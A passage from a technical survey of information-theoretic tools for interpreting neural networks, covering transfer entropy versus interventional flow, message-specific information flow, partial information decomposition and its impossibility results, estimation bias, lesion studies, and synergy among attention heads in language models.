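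Ay and Polani also analyse the variant of the copy system in which one coin toss sets both A and B, and Y equals A. The conditional mutual information between A and Y given B is 0, because an observer who knows B learns nothing more about Y from A. The interventional flow from A to Y with B held fixed is 1 bit. They then change the rule so that Y is a new coin toss whenever A and B differ. An observer cannot detect the change, because A and B never differ without intervention, but the flow from A falls to 0.31 bits. If the experimenter sets B to 0, for example, Y is 0 when A is 0 but random when A is 1.

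That last value depends entirely on how Y responds to a combination that occurs only when someone intervenes. Interventional flow is therefore open to the same objection as an ablation that puts a network into an unnatural state.

### Influence and new information

Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, compared the two measures on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that are each 0 or 1 and all update at once. Under the rule they used, known as rule 54, a cell's next state is (left neighbour OR right neighbour) XOR its own state. The left neighbour thus makes a difference only when the right one is 0. If all cells were independent coin tosses, the flow from the left neighbour would be half a bit. In the patterns that rule 54 produces, the values for influence from the left neighbour were:

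| Measure | Bits |
|---|---|
| Transfer entropy, given the cell's last 16 states | 0.080 |
| Transfer entropy, given its last 16 states and the right neighbour | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy, given only its present state and the right neighbour | 0.521 |
| Interventional information flow | 0.523 |

Rule 54 produces a regular background across which small patterns, called gliders, travel and collide. In the background, a cell's last 16 states predict its next one almost perfectly, so transfer entropy is close to zero. Transfer entropy is high only where a glider arrives, because the cell's own past doesn't predict the glider. But changing a neighbour in the background would still change the cell, and interventional flow is about as high there as in the gliders.

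Lizier and Prokopenko regard both results as correct answers to different questions. Interventional flow shows which cells influence which others, and transfer entropy shows where information arrives that the receiver didn't already have. They recommend establishing the influences first and computing transfer entropy only along them. They also found positive transfer entropy between cells two places apart, which cannot influence each other in a single step. It was positive because the distant cell was correlated with the real source in between.

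Transfer entropy came very close to interventional flow when it was conditioned on exactly the other direct causes of the cell's next state. An analyst who knows those causes can therefore approximate a causal effect from observation, provided the data contain the necessary combinations. Lizier and Prokopenko give the example of a short circuit that starts a fire only near flammable material. If the data never include a short circuit near flammable material without some other trigger for the fire, transfer entropy cannot reveal the link. Like SURD, the approximation is mainly useful where interventions are impossible.

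### Joint influence on one target

Both measures can be misleading when a module computes XOR. *Information Flows?* (James, Barnett and Crutchfield, 2015) describes two modules, A and B, whose states are independent fair coin tosses at every step, and a third, Y, whose next state is the XOR of the two. The transfer entropy from A to Y is 0, and so is that from B to Y, although A and B together determine Y completely. Conditioning on the other module's past raises each value to 1 bit, so the two values add up to 2 bits, although Y has an entropy of only 1 bit.

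As James and colleagues explain, conditioning on B removes the information that A shares with B but adds the information that only A and B together provide. Even ordinary transfer entropy can mislead in this way, because it conditions on the receiver's past. If B's next state is the XOR of A's and B's present states, the transfer entropy from A to B is 1 bit, although A alone provides no information about B's next state.

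They conjecture that interventional measures have similar problems, and XOR is an example. If we set A while B remains a fair coin flip, Y is still a fair coin flip, so the flow from A to Y is 0. If we hold B fixed instead, the flow from A is 1 bit, and the flow from B is also 1 bit when we hold A fixed. A diagram with one number per arrow therefore either omits a joint influence or counts it more than once.

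### Following one message

Neither measure shows what the transferred information is about. Venkatesh, Dutta and Grover (2020), in *Information Flow in Computational Systems*, define the flow of information about one chosen variable, M, which they call the message. In a brain or a neural network, M could be the category of the object in an image. They begin with a requirement that any definition should meet: if at some step no connection carries information about M, and no node has M in its memory, then M cannot reappear later.

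A connection can help carry M even if its signal has no mutual information with M, so positive mutual information is not an adequate test. Suppose node A has a random bit M and must pass it to node B. Node C tosses a fair coin to get an independent bit N and sends it to A. At the next step, A sends the XOR of M and N to B, and C sends N to B. B recovers M by taking the XOR of the two signals, though neither signal alone has mutual information with M.

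| M | N | Signal from A: M XOR N | Signal from C: N | B's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

B always recovers M, but each of the two signals alone is a fair coin flip independent of M. Under the obvious definition, M would vanish from the system for one step and then return. Encryption uses this arrangement to hide a message from anyone who intercepts only one signal.

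A better definition has to consider other signals as well. Conditioning on one other signal at a time would solve this case, but it fails if A mixes M with two random bits and B receives those bits separately, because any two of the three signals are still independent of M. Conditioning on all other signals at once fails if a copy of each signal is also in transit, because the copies leave nothing for the original to add. Venkatesh and colleagues therefore say that a connection *E* carries M-information flow if there is at least one set *S* of other connections at the same step for which

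$$I(M;X_E\mid X_S) > 0$$

where *X* stands for the signals. In the example, *I(M; M XOR N | N)* and *I(M; N | M XOR N)* are both 1 bit, so both connections carry flow.

N counts as flow about M, even though C produced it by tossing a coin that has nothing to do with M. Venkatesh and colleagues call a node like C an orphan, because flow about M leaves it although none enters. N and M XOR N are statistically interchangeable, since each is independent of M and each reveals M when combined with the other. A measure based only on the signals at that step must therefore assign flow about M to both or to neither. B also needs N to recover M. If an ablation replaced C's signal to B with 0, B would output M XOR N, which carries no information about M.

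The definition meets the original requirement because of the chain rule for mutual information:

$$I(M;X_1,X_2,X_3,\ldots) = I(M;X_1) + I(M;X_2\mid X_1) + I(M;X_3\mid X_1,X_2) + \ldots$$

If no connection carries flow, every term on the right is zero, so all the signals together contain no information about M, and no later node can compute M from them. Venkatesh and colleagues also prove that whenever a node's output depends on M, a path of connections, each carrying M-information flow, leads to that node from one where M entered. Without such a path, one could draw a boundary around the node that no M-information flow crosses, and everything inside would be independent of M. M-information flow is not conserved, since nodes can copy or discard information.

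### Flow without effect, and effect without flow

Venkatesh, Dutta and colleagues (2021), in *Can Information Flows Suggest Targets for Interventions in Neural Circuits?*, adapted the definition to neural networks. All of a neuron's outgoing connections carry the same activity, so they measure flow for the neuron and then multiply it by the size of each connection's weight *w*:

$$F_M(A) = \max_S\, I(M;A\mid S) \qquad\qquad F_M(E) = |w_E|\,F_M(A)$$

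The maximum is over all sets *S* of neurons in A's layer. They admit that the weighting is a heuristic.

Flow defined this way is observational, and two counterexamples show that it need not match the effect of an intervention. In one, a neuron's activity is strongly related to M, but all its outgoing weights are zero, so removing the neuron changes nothing even though its flow is large. Multiplying the flow by the weights fixes this case, but not one in which a signal passes through one layer and meets zero weights in the next.

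The other counterexample is a gate. One neuron carries M, which is 0 or 1, and another carries an independent variable W, which is 0 or −2 with equal probability. The next neuron outputs M + W, or 0 if the sum is negative, so its output equals M when W is 0 and is always 0 when W is −2. W has no flow about M, because the first neuron already carries M in full and W adds nothing to it. The output is 1 only when M is 1 and W is 0, so it carries only 0.311 bits about M. Removing W by fixing it at 0 keeps the gate open and raises this to the full bit, even though W has no flow about M.

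### Choosing connections to prune

Neither counterexample shows how often flow and effect diverge in trained networks, so Venkatesh and colleagues measured both. Their networks learned to predict a label from data that also contained a protected attribute, such as a person's sex. "Accuracy flow" is flow about the true label, and "bias flow" is flow about the attribute. If flow predicts causal effect, removing connections with a large bias flow should make the output depend less on the attribute.

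To estimate a flow, they trained classifiers to guess the variable from the activity of one or more neurons. If the variable is a fair coin and the classifier is right with probability *a*, the activity *X* must contain at least

$$I(M;X) \ge 1 - H(a)$$

bits about it, where *H(a)* is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability *a*. An accuracy of 75% implies at least 0.19 bits, and 90% implies at least 0.53. If the first figure comes from one neuron and the second from that neuron and another together, the estimate of what the other adds is 0.34 bits. This difference between two lower bounds is not itself a bound, so it can be too high or too low. When it came out negative, they set it to zero.

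The main test used synthetic data with three input features. Two were informative about the label only when the attribute was 1, which created the bias, and the third was equally informative for both groups. The researchers trained 100 networks on the same data, each with three hidden neurons and different random starting weights. They then cut every connection in turn and recorded the change in accuracy and bias. They repeated this with US census data, using sex as the attribute and predicting high or low income, and with MNIST handwritten digits, where the attribute was whether a digit was odd or even.

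The table gives the correlation between a connection's flow and the change in accuracy or bias after cutting it. A negative value means that cutting connections with larger flows tended to lower accuracy or bias more.

| Data and hidden neurons | First measured layer: accuracy, bias | Last layer: accuracy, bias |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 3 | −0.35, −0.47 | −0.20, −0.03 |
| Census, 3 | −0.77, −0.52 | −0.11, −0.18 |
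| Census, 6 in two layers | −0.57, −0.62 | −0.04, −0.10 |
| MNIST, 30 in five layers | −0.12, −0.04 | +0.03, +0.12 |

In the first layer of the small networks, flow loosely predicts the effect of pruning. On the synthetic data, it accounts for about 12% of the variation in accuracy loss and 22% of the variation in bias reduction. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest that the correlations are weak in the last layer because of redundancy. That layer's connections lead to two output neurons that encode the same answer, so cutting a connection to one leaves the other intact. If they are right, the weak correlations don't necessarily mean the flow estimate is wrong, because cutting a single connection understates its importance when it has a backup.

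They also reduced weights gradually, starting with the neurons or connections that had the highest ratio of bias flow to accuracy flow. On the synthetic data, this lowered bias by almost 10 percentage points on average, while accuracy fell by about 2 points. Pruning in the opposite order increased bias, and accuracy eventually fell. On the census data, random pruning gave results between the two orders, so the benefit of following the ranking does not come only from weakening the network, which any pruning does.

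In the MNIST networks the correlations were close to zero, with the strongest in any layer at −0.19. Pruning by the ratio of flows still gave a similar trade-off between bias and accuracy when it removed enough connections. Venkatesh and colleagues think that any one connection has too little effect in a larger network for a clear relationship to appear. But for MNIST they also switched to a faster, correlation-based estimator, which had failed on the synthetic data because it cannot detect non-linear relationships. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of network size from that of a poorer estimate. These networks had only 30 hidden neurons, so even a favourable result would be weak evidence about language models.

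### Flow in transformers

One obstacle in a transformer is the number of sets to condition on. GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads per layer, so for each head there are 2,048 possible sets of other heads in the same layer. An MLP layer has thousands of neurons, which makes checking every set impossible. Each attention head's output is also a long list of numbers rather than a single bit.

*Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) relates transfer entropy to next-token prediction. Transfer entropy measures how much one sequence's past improves the prediction of another, beyond what the other's own past provides, and transformers learn to make predictions of this kind. An estimator called TREET uses a transformer to measure transfer entropy between time series. Its results do not show what information the transformer's own heads pass to one another.

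*InfoFlow* (2026) tracks information inside small transformers using sets of input positions instead of bits. Each position starts with a set containing only itself, and a head adds the set from the position it attends to most. In one example, the target is the smallest inner product between any two tokens in a sequence of four. After two layers, the set at the position that produces the answer is {1, 3}, the positions of the two tokens that determine the target. With an induction head, the set at "Okafor" would contain the positions of both "Mira" and "Okafor" after the first layer, and the second layer would add that set to the one at the later "Mira". The sets show where information could have come from, but not how much arrived or whether the output depends on it. Testing that dependence still takes an ablation.

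## Splitting information into unique, redundant and synergistic parts

Partial information decomposition (PID) measures joint information separately, which the measures of information flow do not. *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information* (Williams and Beer, 2010) proposed it to split the information that several sources, here modules, provide about a target into parts that don't overlap.

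### Three equations, four unknowns

Two modules can inform an observer about Y in four ways. Redundant information R is available from either module by itself, unique information U comes from only one of them, and synergistic information S requires both. The parts have to add up to the mutual information that one can already measure:

$$\begin{aligned}I(A;Y) &= R + U_A\\ I(B;Y) &= R + U_B\\ I(A,B;Y) &= R + U_A + U_B + S\end{aligned}$$

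These are three equations with four unknowns, so an analyst must define one part independently, and the other three follow by subtraction. Most proposals define redundancy. The simplest is the minimum-mutual-information rule (MMI), which sets it to the smaller of the two modules' amounts:

$$R = \min\big(I(A;Y),\,I(B;Y)\big)$$

Jansma applies the same minimum to causal effects. In AND, the 0.311 bits that each module carries are all redundant, leaving 0.811 − 0.311 = 0.5 bits of synergy. In XOR, the full 1 bit is synergistic.

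| System | *I(A;Y)* | *I(B;Y)* | *I(A,B;Y)* | Redundant | Unique to A | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| AND, OR | 0.311 | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.5 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The row for the sum is surprising because it shows as much synergy as XOR, even though the modules' outputs only add. If A is 1, Y can still be 1 or 2, and an observer needs B to tell which. Synergy therefore doesn't imply that one module changes the effect of the other.

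Under MMI, synergy is the information that the less informative module adds to the more informative one, which equals *I(A,B;Y)* minus the larger of the two single amounts. Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues (2025) prove in *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* that if no part may be negative, redundancy can be at most the MMI value and at least *I(A;Y)* + *I(B;Y)* − *I(A,B;Y)*. MMI therefore gives the largest redundancy and the largest synergy that this condition allows. For AND, redundancy can be between 0 and 0.311 bits, and synergy between 0.189 and 0.5 bits.

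### The same amount or the same information

MMI compares the amount of information two modules carry about Y but ignores its content. Suppose Y is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. Module A outputs 1 when Y is 2 and 0 otherwise, and module B outputs 1 when Y is 1 and 0 otherwise. Each module carries 0.918 bits about Y, and MMI classifies all of it as redundant, even though the modules detect different values.

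Williams and Beer's own definition, *I*_min, takes the minimum separately for each value of the target and then averages:

$$I_{min} = \sum_y p(y)\,\min_{X\in\{A,B\}} I(Y{=}y;X) \qquad I(Y{=}y;X) = \sum_x p(x\mid y)\,\log_2\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}$$

If Y is 1, B identifies it and provides 1.585 bits. A only rules out 2, which raises the probability of 1 from a third to a half and provides 0.585 bits. The minimum is 0.585 bits for all three values of Y. This leaves a third of a bit unique to each module and a third of a bit of synergy.

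But *I*_min can also count equal amounts of information as the same information. If A and B are independent coin tosses and the target is the pair (A, B), each module provides 1 bit about every outcome, so *I*_min gives 1 bit of redundancy. *A Bivariate Measure of Redundant Information* criticized this result and proposed what is now called the identity property: when the target is the pair (A, B), the redundancy should equal the information that A and B carry about each other, which is zero for independent coins.

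The BROJA measure, named after the initials of its five authors, has this property for two sources. It defines the unique information of A as the smallest value of *I(A;Y|B)* across all joint distributions that leave the relationship between A and Y, and between B and Y, unchanged. In AND, the two modules relate to Y in the same way, so in one of these distributions they are copies of each other. A then adds no information about Y beyond what B provides, so its unique information is zero, as under MMI.

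The shared-exclusion measure gives AND a different split. It asks what an observer learns from being told only that at least one of the statements "A = *a*" and "B = *b*" is true:

$$R = \sum_{a,b,y} p(a,b,y)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid A{=}a \text{ or } B{=}b)}{P(y)}$$

If both inputs of AND are 0, the statement "A = 0 or B = 0" rules out an output of 1, so the probability of the correct output, 0, rises from 3/4 to 1, a gain of 0.415 bits. If both are 1, the probability of the correct output rises from 1/4 to 1/3, also a gain of 0.415 bits. In the two mixed cases it falls from 3/4 to 2/3, a loss of 0.170 bits. Averaging over the four input pairs gives 0.123 bits of redundancy, which leaves 0.189 bits unique to each module and 0.311 bits of synergy.

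The table gives the redundancy, the unique information of each module and the synergy, in that order.

| System | MMI | *I*_min | BROJA | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.311, 0, 0.5 | 0.123, 0.189, 0.311 |
| XOR | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | −0.585, 0.585, 0.415 |
| Target is the pair (A, B) | 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.415 |
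| Three values | 0.918, 0, 0.667 | 0.585, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.252, 0.667, 0 | 0.390, 0.528, 0.138 |

For the three-valued target, the four measures give synergies ranging from zero to two thirds of a bit, although they all use the same probabilities. The redundancy in XOR is negative because the shared statement makes the correct output less likely. For example, when A = B = 0, the statement "A = 0 or B = 0" leaves three equally likely rows, two of which have the wrong output.

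Riedl and Rosas report that many definitions agree in practical cases, but they advise choosing one to suit the data and the problem. MMI is the standard choice for variables with a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. For other data, they regard it as an upper bound on redundancy, so by the equations above it also gives an upper bound on synergy.

### Three or more modules

With three modules, information can also be available from A alone and, separately, from B and C together. Each part of the decomposition corresponds to a list of groups, any one of which is enough to provide the information. No group in a list may contain another, because adding C to a group that is already sufficient changes nothing. For three modules there are 18 such lists:

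| Where the information is available | Example | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the three modules | A; B; C | 1 |
| Either of two modules | A; B | 3 |
| One module, or the other two together | A; BC | 3 |
| One module only | A | 3 |
| Any pair | AB; AC; BC | 1 |
| Either of two pairs | AB; AC | 3 |
| One pair only | AB | 3 |
| All three together only | ABC | 1 |

Williams and Beer arrange these terms in a lattice, with information that is easier to obtain placed lower. The redundancy of a list is the sum of its own term and all terms below it, so Möbius inversion recovers each term from the redundancies.

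Under the two-out-of-three rule, modules A, B and C are fair coins and Y is 1 when at least two of them are 1. One module carries 0.189 bits about Y, a pair carries 0.5 and all three carry 1. Under MMI, 0.189 bits are available from any one module, another 0.311 from any pair, and the last 0.5 only from all three. The other 15 terms are zero. If Y is instead 1 when an odd number of modules are 1, the whole bit is available only from all three together.

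The number of terms grows much faster than the number of equations:

| Modules | Terms | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 18 | 7 |
| 4 | 166 | 15 |
| 8 | more than 5 × 10²² | 255 |

Researchers therefore rarely compute the full decomposition for more than a few modules. Many instead compute the synergy of every pair and average the results. Studies of language models often combine this with integrated information decomposition (ΦID), which extends the decomposition to targets with several parts. One test for emergence in groups of agents also uses pairs. Like pairwise interaction indices, the average can miss information that depends on three modules together, and under the odd-number rule, for example, it is zero.

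### Properties that cannot hold together

Existing definitions of redundancy have different advantages, but several proofs show that no single definition can have certain combinations of them.

Matthias and colleagues consider three properties of ordinary mutual information. No part of the split should be negative. Relabelling the target's values or reordering its components should change nothing. Redundancy should follow a chain rule, so that the redundancy about a two-component target equals the redundancy about one component plus the redundancy about the other given the first. Their counterexample has two independent coins, A and B, and a target that consists of A and X, where X = A XOR B.

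If we take A first, the two coins share no redundant information about A, because B carries no information about it. Once A is known, they share none about X either, because A has nothing more to add. The total is 0 bits. If we take X first, there is no redundancy about X, because neither coin alone reveals anything about it. Once X is known, A and B each determine A completely, which makes 1 bit of redundancy. The total is therefore 0 bits or 1 bit depending on the order of the steps, although the order should not matter.

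Any definition must therefore give up at least one of the three properties. *I*_min and BROJA violate the chain rule, while the shared-exclusion measure satisfies it but allows negative parts. Matthias and colleagues also construct a measure that satisfies the chain rule and has no negative parts, but its values depend on the order of the target's components. They consider invariance under relabelling the hardest property to give up, since an observer's uncertainty should not depend on the names of the outcomes.

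*Reconsidering unique information* (2014) proved that the identity property is also incompatible with the combination of non-negative parts and Williams and Beer's basic axioms. In an example with three modules, two are the coins A and B from before, the third is C = A XOR B, and the target is all three values. Each module carries 1 bit about the target, but the total is only 2 bits because any two modules determine the third, so some modules must share information. But any two modules are independent and together specify the target, so the identity property requires that they share nothing. Matthias and colleagues show that the conflict arises for three or more sources, even if the identity property is required only for independent sources. With two sources, the properties are compatible, and BROJA has all of them.

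Some researchers blame the lattice itself for this result. Under the axioms of *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), three terms in this example are 1 bit each, so their sum exceeds the 2 bits available. The paper proposes a different rule for adding the terms. *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition* (2025) describes two systems with identical terms but different total information, so the total cannot be computed from the terms alone. Matthias and colleagues instead consider it part of the definition of a decomposition that the terms add up to the mutual information, and look for another property to drop.

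*Partial Information Decomposition When Some Sources Are Known* (Gutknecht, 2026) gives the most recent proof. It compares two ways to decompose information when an observer already knows one of the sources. The first decomposes the information from all sources, then discards whatever the known source already provides. The second splits the data by the value of the known source, decomposes each subset and averages the results. The paper proves that with three or more sources, any measure without negative parts will give different answers in some cases, depending on which procedure is used.

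In his counterexample, the known source C is independent of Y but determines which of the other two sources, A or B, depends on Y. For instance, suppose C and Y are independent fair coin flips. If C is 0, A equals Y and B is always 0, and if C is 1, B equals Y and A is always 1. Only one of A and B varies within the subset for each value of C, so averaging over the subsets gives no redundancy. But in the full data A and B each provide 0.311 bits about Y and together provide only 0.5, so at least 0.12 bits must be redundant.

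In experiments on networks, a researcher who computes redundancy separately for each prompt type may get a different result from one who includes prompt type as a source, and neither has necessarily made a mistake. Unlike *I*_min, the shared-exclusion measure avoids this discrepancy by allowing negative parts.

### The balance of redundancy and synergy

O-information replaces the lattice with a single number. For *n* variables $Z = (Z_1,\ldots,Z_n)$, it is

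$$\Omega(Z) = (n-2)\,H(Z) + \sum_{j=1}^{n}\big[H(Z_j) - H(Z_{-j})\big]$$

where $Z_{-j}$ stands for all the variables except $Z_j$. A positive value means that redundancy dominates, and a negative value that synergy does. For two modules and a target, the formula reduces to

$$\Omega(A,B,Y) = I(A;Y) + I(B;Y) - I(A,B;Y) = R - S$$

R − S is +1 for duplicate, −1 for XOR and −0.189 for AND. The value for AND doesn't depend on the definition of redundancy, because changing the definition shifts R and S by equal amounts.

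An O-information near zero, however, can mean either that there is little redundancy and synergy or that the two cancel. Suppose A and B each output two bits. One bit is the same in both modules, and the other is an independent coin toss in each. If the target consists of the common bit and the XOR of the two coin tosses, redundancy and synergy are each 1 bit, so O-information is zero. It is also zero when A and B are single independent coin tosses and the target is the pair (A, B), because each module then supplies a different half of the target.

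Both systems have the same three mutual information values, 1, 1 and 2 bits. MMI uses only these values, so it cannot distinguish the systems either and assigns each 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. BROJA distinguishes them and assigns no redundancy or synergy to the second. Williams and Beer describe a similar cancellation, between half a bit of redundancy and half a bit of synergy, in an older measure, interaction information. For three variables, interaction information is O-information with the sign reversed.

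For larger groups, O-information is more useful than interaction information. Interaction information is +1 both when the target is the XOR of three coins and when three modules all copy the target, whereas O-information is −2 in the first case and +2 in the second. But O-information does not distinguish the target from the modules. If modules A, B and C satisfy C = A XOR B and the target Y is an unrelated coin, the O-information of all four variables is −1, although the modules carry no information about Y.

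### Estimating information from samples

The toy systems have known probabilities, but an analyst has to estimate those of a trained network. A common method, the plug-in estimator, sorts each neuron's activity into bins, counts how often each combination of bins occurs and treats the frequencies as probabilities. With few samples, it gives positive estimates of information even when the true value is zero. In the extreme case, every combination occurs only once, so each seems to predict the target perfectly.

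For a source with *K* possible states, a target with *L* and *N* independent samples, the average excess when the two are unrelated is approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{(K-1)(L-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

The approximation needs many more samples than combinations. A pair of neurons has far more joint states than one neuron, so the error is largest in the quantity from which one computes synergy. With 1,000 samples and a target that has two values, it is:

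| Bins per neuron | Bias for one neuron | Bias for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.001 bits | 0.006 bits |
| 10 | 0.006 bits | 0.071 bits |

With ten bins, two irrelevant neurons would therefore seem to have about 0.065 bits of synergy under MMI. Ten times as many samples would reduce this to a tenth. Using fewer bins also helps, but coarse bins can discard real information. Another correction is to subtract the approximate bias. A third is to repeat the calculation many times, randomly shuffling the target's values among the samples each time, and subtract the average result. Shuffling removes all real information about the target, so whatever remains estimates the bias.

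A Gaussian copula avoids bins. It replaces each value with its rank, converts the ranks to a bell curve and calculates information from the correlations. This needs fewer samples, but the correlations describe only pairs of variables. The method can detect the kind of synergy found in sums, but it finds no information in a pure XOR relationship because every pair of variables is uncorrelated.

### Does synergy predict the effect of lesions?

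If synergy identifies neurons that matter in combination, removing those neurons should damage a network more than removing others. In *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, Proca and colleagues tested this on the copy and XOR tasks. They trained ten networks per setting, each with two hidden layers of ten neurons, using dropout probabilities of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5.

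To measure synergy, they sorted each neuron's activity into three bins and used the joint state of the following layer as the target. They computed the decomposition for every pair of neurons in a layer and expressed it as a share of the pair's mutual information. A neuron's synergy score was the average over all pairs that included it. MMI and *I*_min gave consistent results, with slightly more synergy under MMI. Sampling bias should be a minor concern, because two input bits allow only four inputs and the trained network always responds the same way to a given input.

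They then silenced neurons one after another by setting their outputs to zero, without retraining. One version began with the most synergistic neurons in each layer, the other with the least synergistic.

- Removing the most synergistic neurons lowered accuracy more, especially in the XOR networks.
- Dropout increased redundancy in the hidden layers on both tasks. Copy networks trained with it kept their performance until they had lost more than half of their neurons.
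- XOR networks trained with dropout still failed quickly when they lost their most synergistic neurons, but much less so when they lost the least synergistic.

The increase in redundancy supports Lange and colleagues' suggestion that dropout makes neurons near-copies of one another. The lesion result is harder to interpret. Under MMI, a neuron adds no synergy to a pair if it is always silent or if it duplicates its partner, and either kind of neuron is usually safe to remove. The ranking may therefore separate neurons that carry new information from neurons that do not, whether or not the network combines their signals. Proca and colleagues list several possible explanations, including that synergistic neurons may simply carry more information collectively.

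Their other experiments varied the information a network had to combine. Agents in a simulated 3D environment became more synergistic when the task changed from an XOR of two bits to an XOR of three. Lengthening the path to the reward while keeping the same XOR did not increase synergy. Recurrent networks that learned two decision tasks at the same time had more synergy when the tasks used different sets of inputs than when they shared the same set. These results connect synergy to combining inputs more directly than the lesion experiments do, although they don't show that synergy causes the networks' performance.

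Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, tested how well the information in single neurons predicts the damage from removing them. They ranked neurons in image classifiers by their mutual information with the correct class and silenced progressively more of them. They averaged results over 50 networks per setting for handwritten digits and clothing, and over 35 for CIFAR-10. When they ranked all neurons of a digit network together, removing the least informative ones did more damage than removing neurons at random. But within a single layer of networks with the ReLU activation function, which sets negative values to zero, removing more informative neurons did more damage.

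The contradiction arises because individual neurons in later layers carry more information, so removing neurons by their rank across the whole network mostly removes early-layer neurons first. Proca and colleagues also ranked neurons within layers, where single-neuron information can already predict damage. To show that synergy improves this prediction, a lesion experiment would have to compare ranking by synergy with ranking by single-neuron information in the same networks.

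Clauw, Marinazzo and Stramaglia (2022), in *Higher-order mutual information reveals synergistic sub-networks for multi-neuron importance*, compared synergy with single-neuron information, retraining the networks instead of only silencing neurons. Their reason was essentially spoofing, which makes a drop in accuracy after a lesion hard to interpret.

They trained 20 networks on handwritten digits. Each network had three hidden layers of 20 neurons and an accuracy of at least 96%. In each layer, they searched for the group of neurons that, together with the correct label, had the lowest O-information. They tested all 38,760 possible groups of six and built larger groups by adding one neuron at a time. They then reset the selected neurons to their initial weights and retrained them while keeping the others frozen.

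The synergistic groups lost the least accuracy compared with the original networks. Groups selected by single-neuron information, estimated in two different ways, did about as well as random ones. This supports selecting neurons as a group, but the advantage may come from avoiding duplicates. Ranking neurons individually can select several near-copies of the same informative neuron, which a search for low O-information tends to reject. Retraining also shows what a group of neurons can learn, whereas a lesion tests what the original network relied on.

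O-information has no designated target, so a low value may reflect relationships among the neurons that are unrelated to the digit. The estimates are also uncertain because Clauw and colleagues used a Gaussian copula, which cannot detect XOR-like relationships. The method also depends on ranking values, but digit classes have no meaningful order.

Clauw and colleagues also found that redundancy dominated the first layers and synergy the last. Amjad and colleagues had inferred that redundancy dominates late layers, because single neurons there carry more information about the class than those in earlier layers, while the layer as a whole cannot carry more than earlier layers do. The two studies measured different things. Clauw and colleagues searched for the groups with the most extreme values in each layer, and a layer can contain one very synergistic group even if most of its neurons are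 redundant.

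## Synergy between components of language models

Clauw and colleagues measured synergy in networks with 60 hidden neurons and one label to predict. A language model has far more modules, and it has no single label to predict because it produces text one token at a time. Two studies from 2026 therefore measure how well the activity of a model's attention heads predicts their activity one token later. This requires a decomposition in which the target has several parts.

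### Information that stays joint

Integrated information decomposition (ΦID) splits the information that two modules' present states carry about both modules' next states:

$$I(A_t,B_t;\,A_{t+1},B_{t+1})$$

PID sorts information by where an observer can find it: in either module, in A only, in B only, or only in the pair. ΦID does this for both the present states and the next states, which gives 4 × 4 = 16 terms. For example, if A's next state is the XOR of both present states, the information is synergistic now and unique to A one step later.

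The studies of attention heads use two of the 16 terms. "Synergy" is information that only the pair holds, both now and one step later (Syn→Syn). "Redundancy" is information that each module holds, both now and one step later (Red→Red).

As in PID, the terms depend on a rule for redundancy. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, use a version of MMI that covers both steps:

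$$I_\cap(\alpha\to\beta)=\min_{S\in\alpha,\;T\in\beta} I(S_t;\,T_{t+1})$$

Here α lists the modules or groups that hold the information now, and β lists those that hold it later. For Red→Red, both lists are "A; B", so the result is the smallest of four amounts, each between one module now and one module later. Möbius inversion over both lists gives the other terms. Four small systems show what the two scores pick up, in bits:

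| System | What happens at the next step | Red→Red | Syn→Syn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared bit | A and B are copies of one coin toss, and both keep it | 1 | 0 |
| Shared parity | A and B are new coin tosses, but they differ only if they differed before | 0 | 1 |
| XOR | A becomes A XOR B, and B is a new coin toss | 0 | 0 |
| Separate bits | A and B are independent coin tosses, and each keeps its own | 0 | 2 |

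Syn→Syn measures joint information that remains joint over time, so it misses a joint computation whose result is held in a single module. The XOR system therefore scores zero, even though A's next state depends on both modules.

The score in the last row is an artefact of MMI. The two modules are unrelated, yet they score higher than the two that share a parity. MMI counts their equal amounts of information as overlap, and the subtraction turns this overlap into synergy. The other terms, some of them negative, cancel out. For any two unrelated modules, the score is twice the smaller of the amounts of information that each carries about its own next state.

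### A synergistic core in the middle layers

Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, applied ΦID to models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families and to DeepSeek V2 Lite. The modules were attention heads, except in DeepSeek, where they were experts, alternative blocks of neurons of which the model uses only a few for each token. The procedure had five steps:

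1. Each model answered 60 prompts, from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue, with 100 tokens per answer.
2. At every token, the researchers recorded the L2 norm of each head's output, which is the length of the output vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).
3. For every pair of heads, they computed Syn→Syn and Red→Red from the two series of norms.
4. They averaged these values over time, prompts and all pairs that included a given head.
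5. They ranked the heads by synergy and by redundancy, and subtracted the second rank from the first.

If a model's 100 heads are ranked from lowest to highest, a head that ranks 90th for synergy and 20th for redundancy scores +70. The scores average zero across the heads of any network, trained or untrained. A positive score therefore means only that a head ranks higher for synergy than for redundancy, not that it has more synergy than redundancy in bits.

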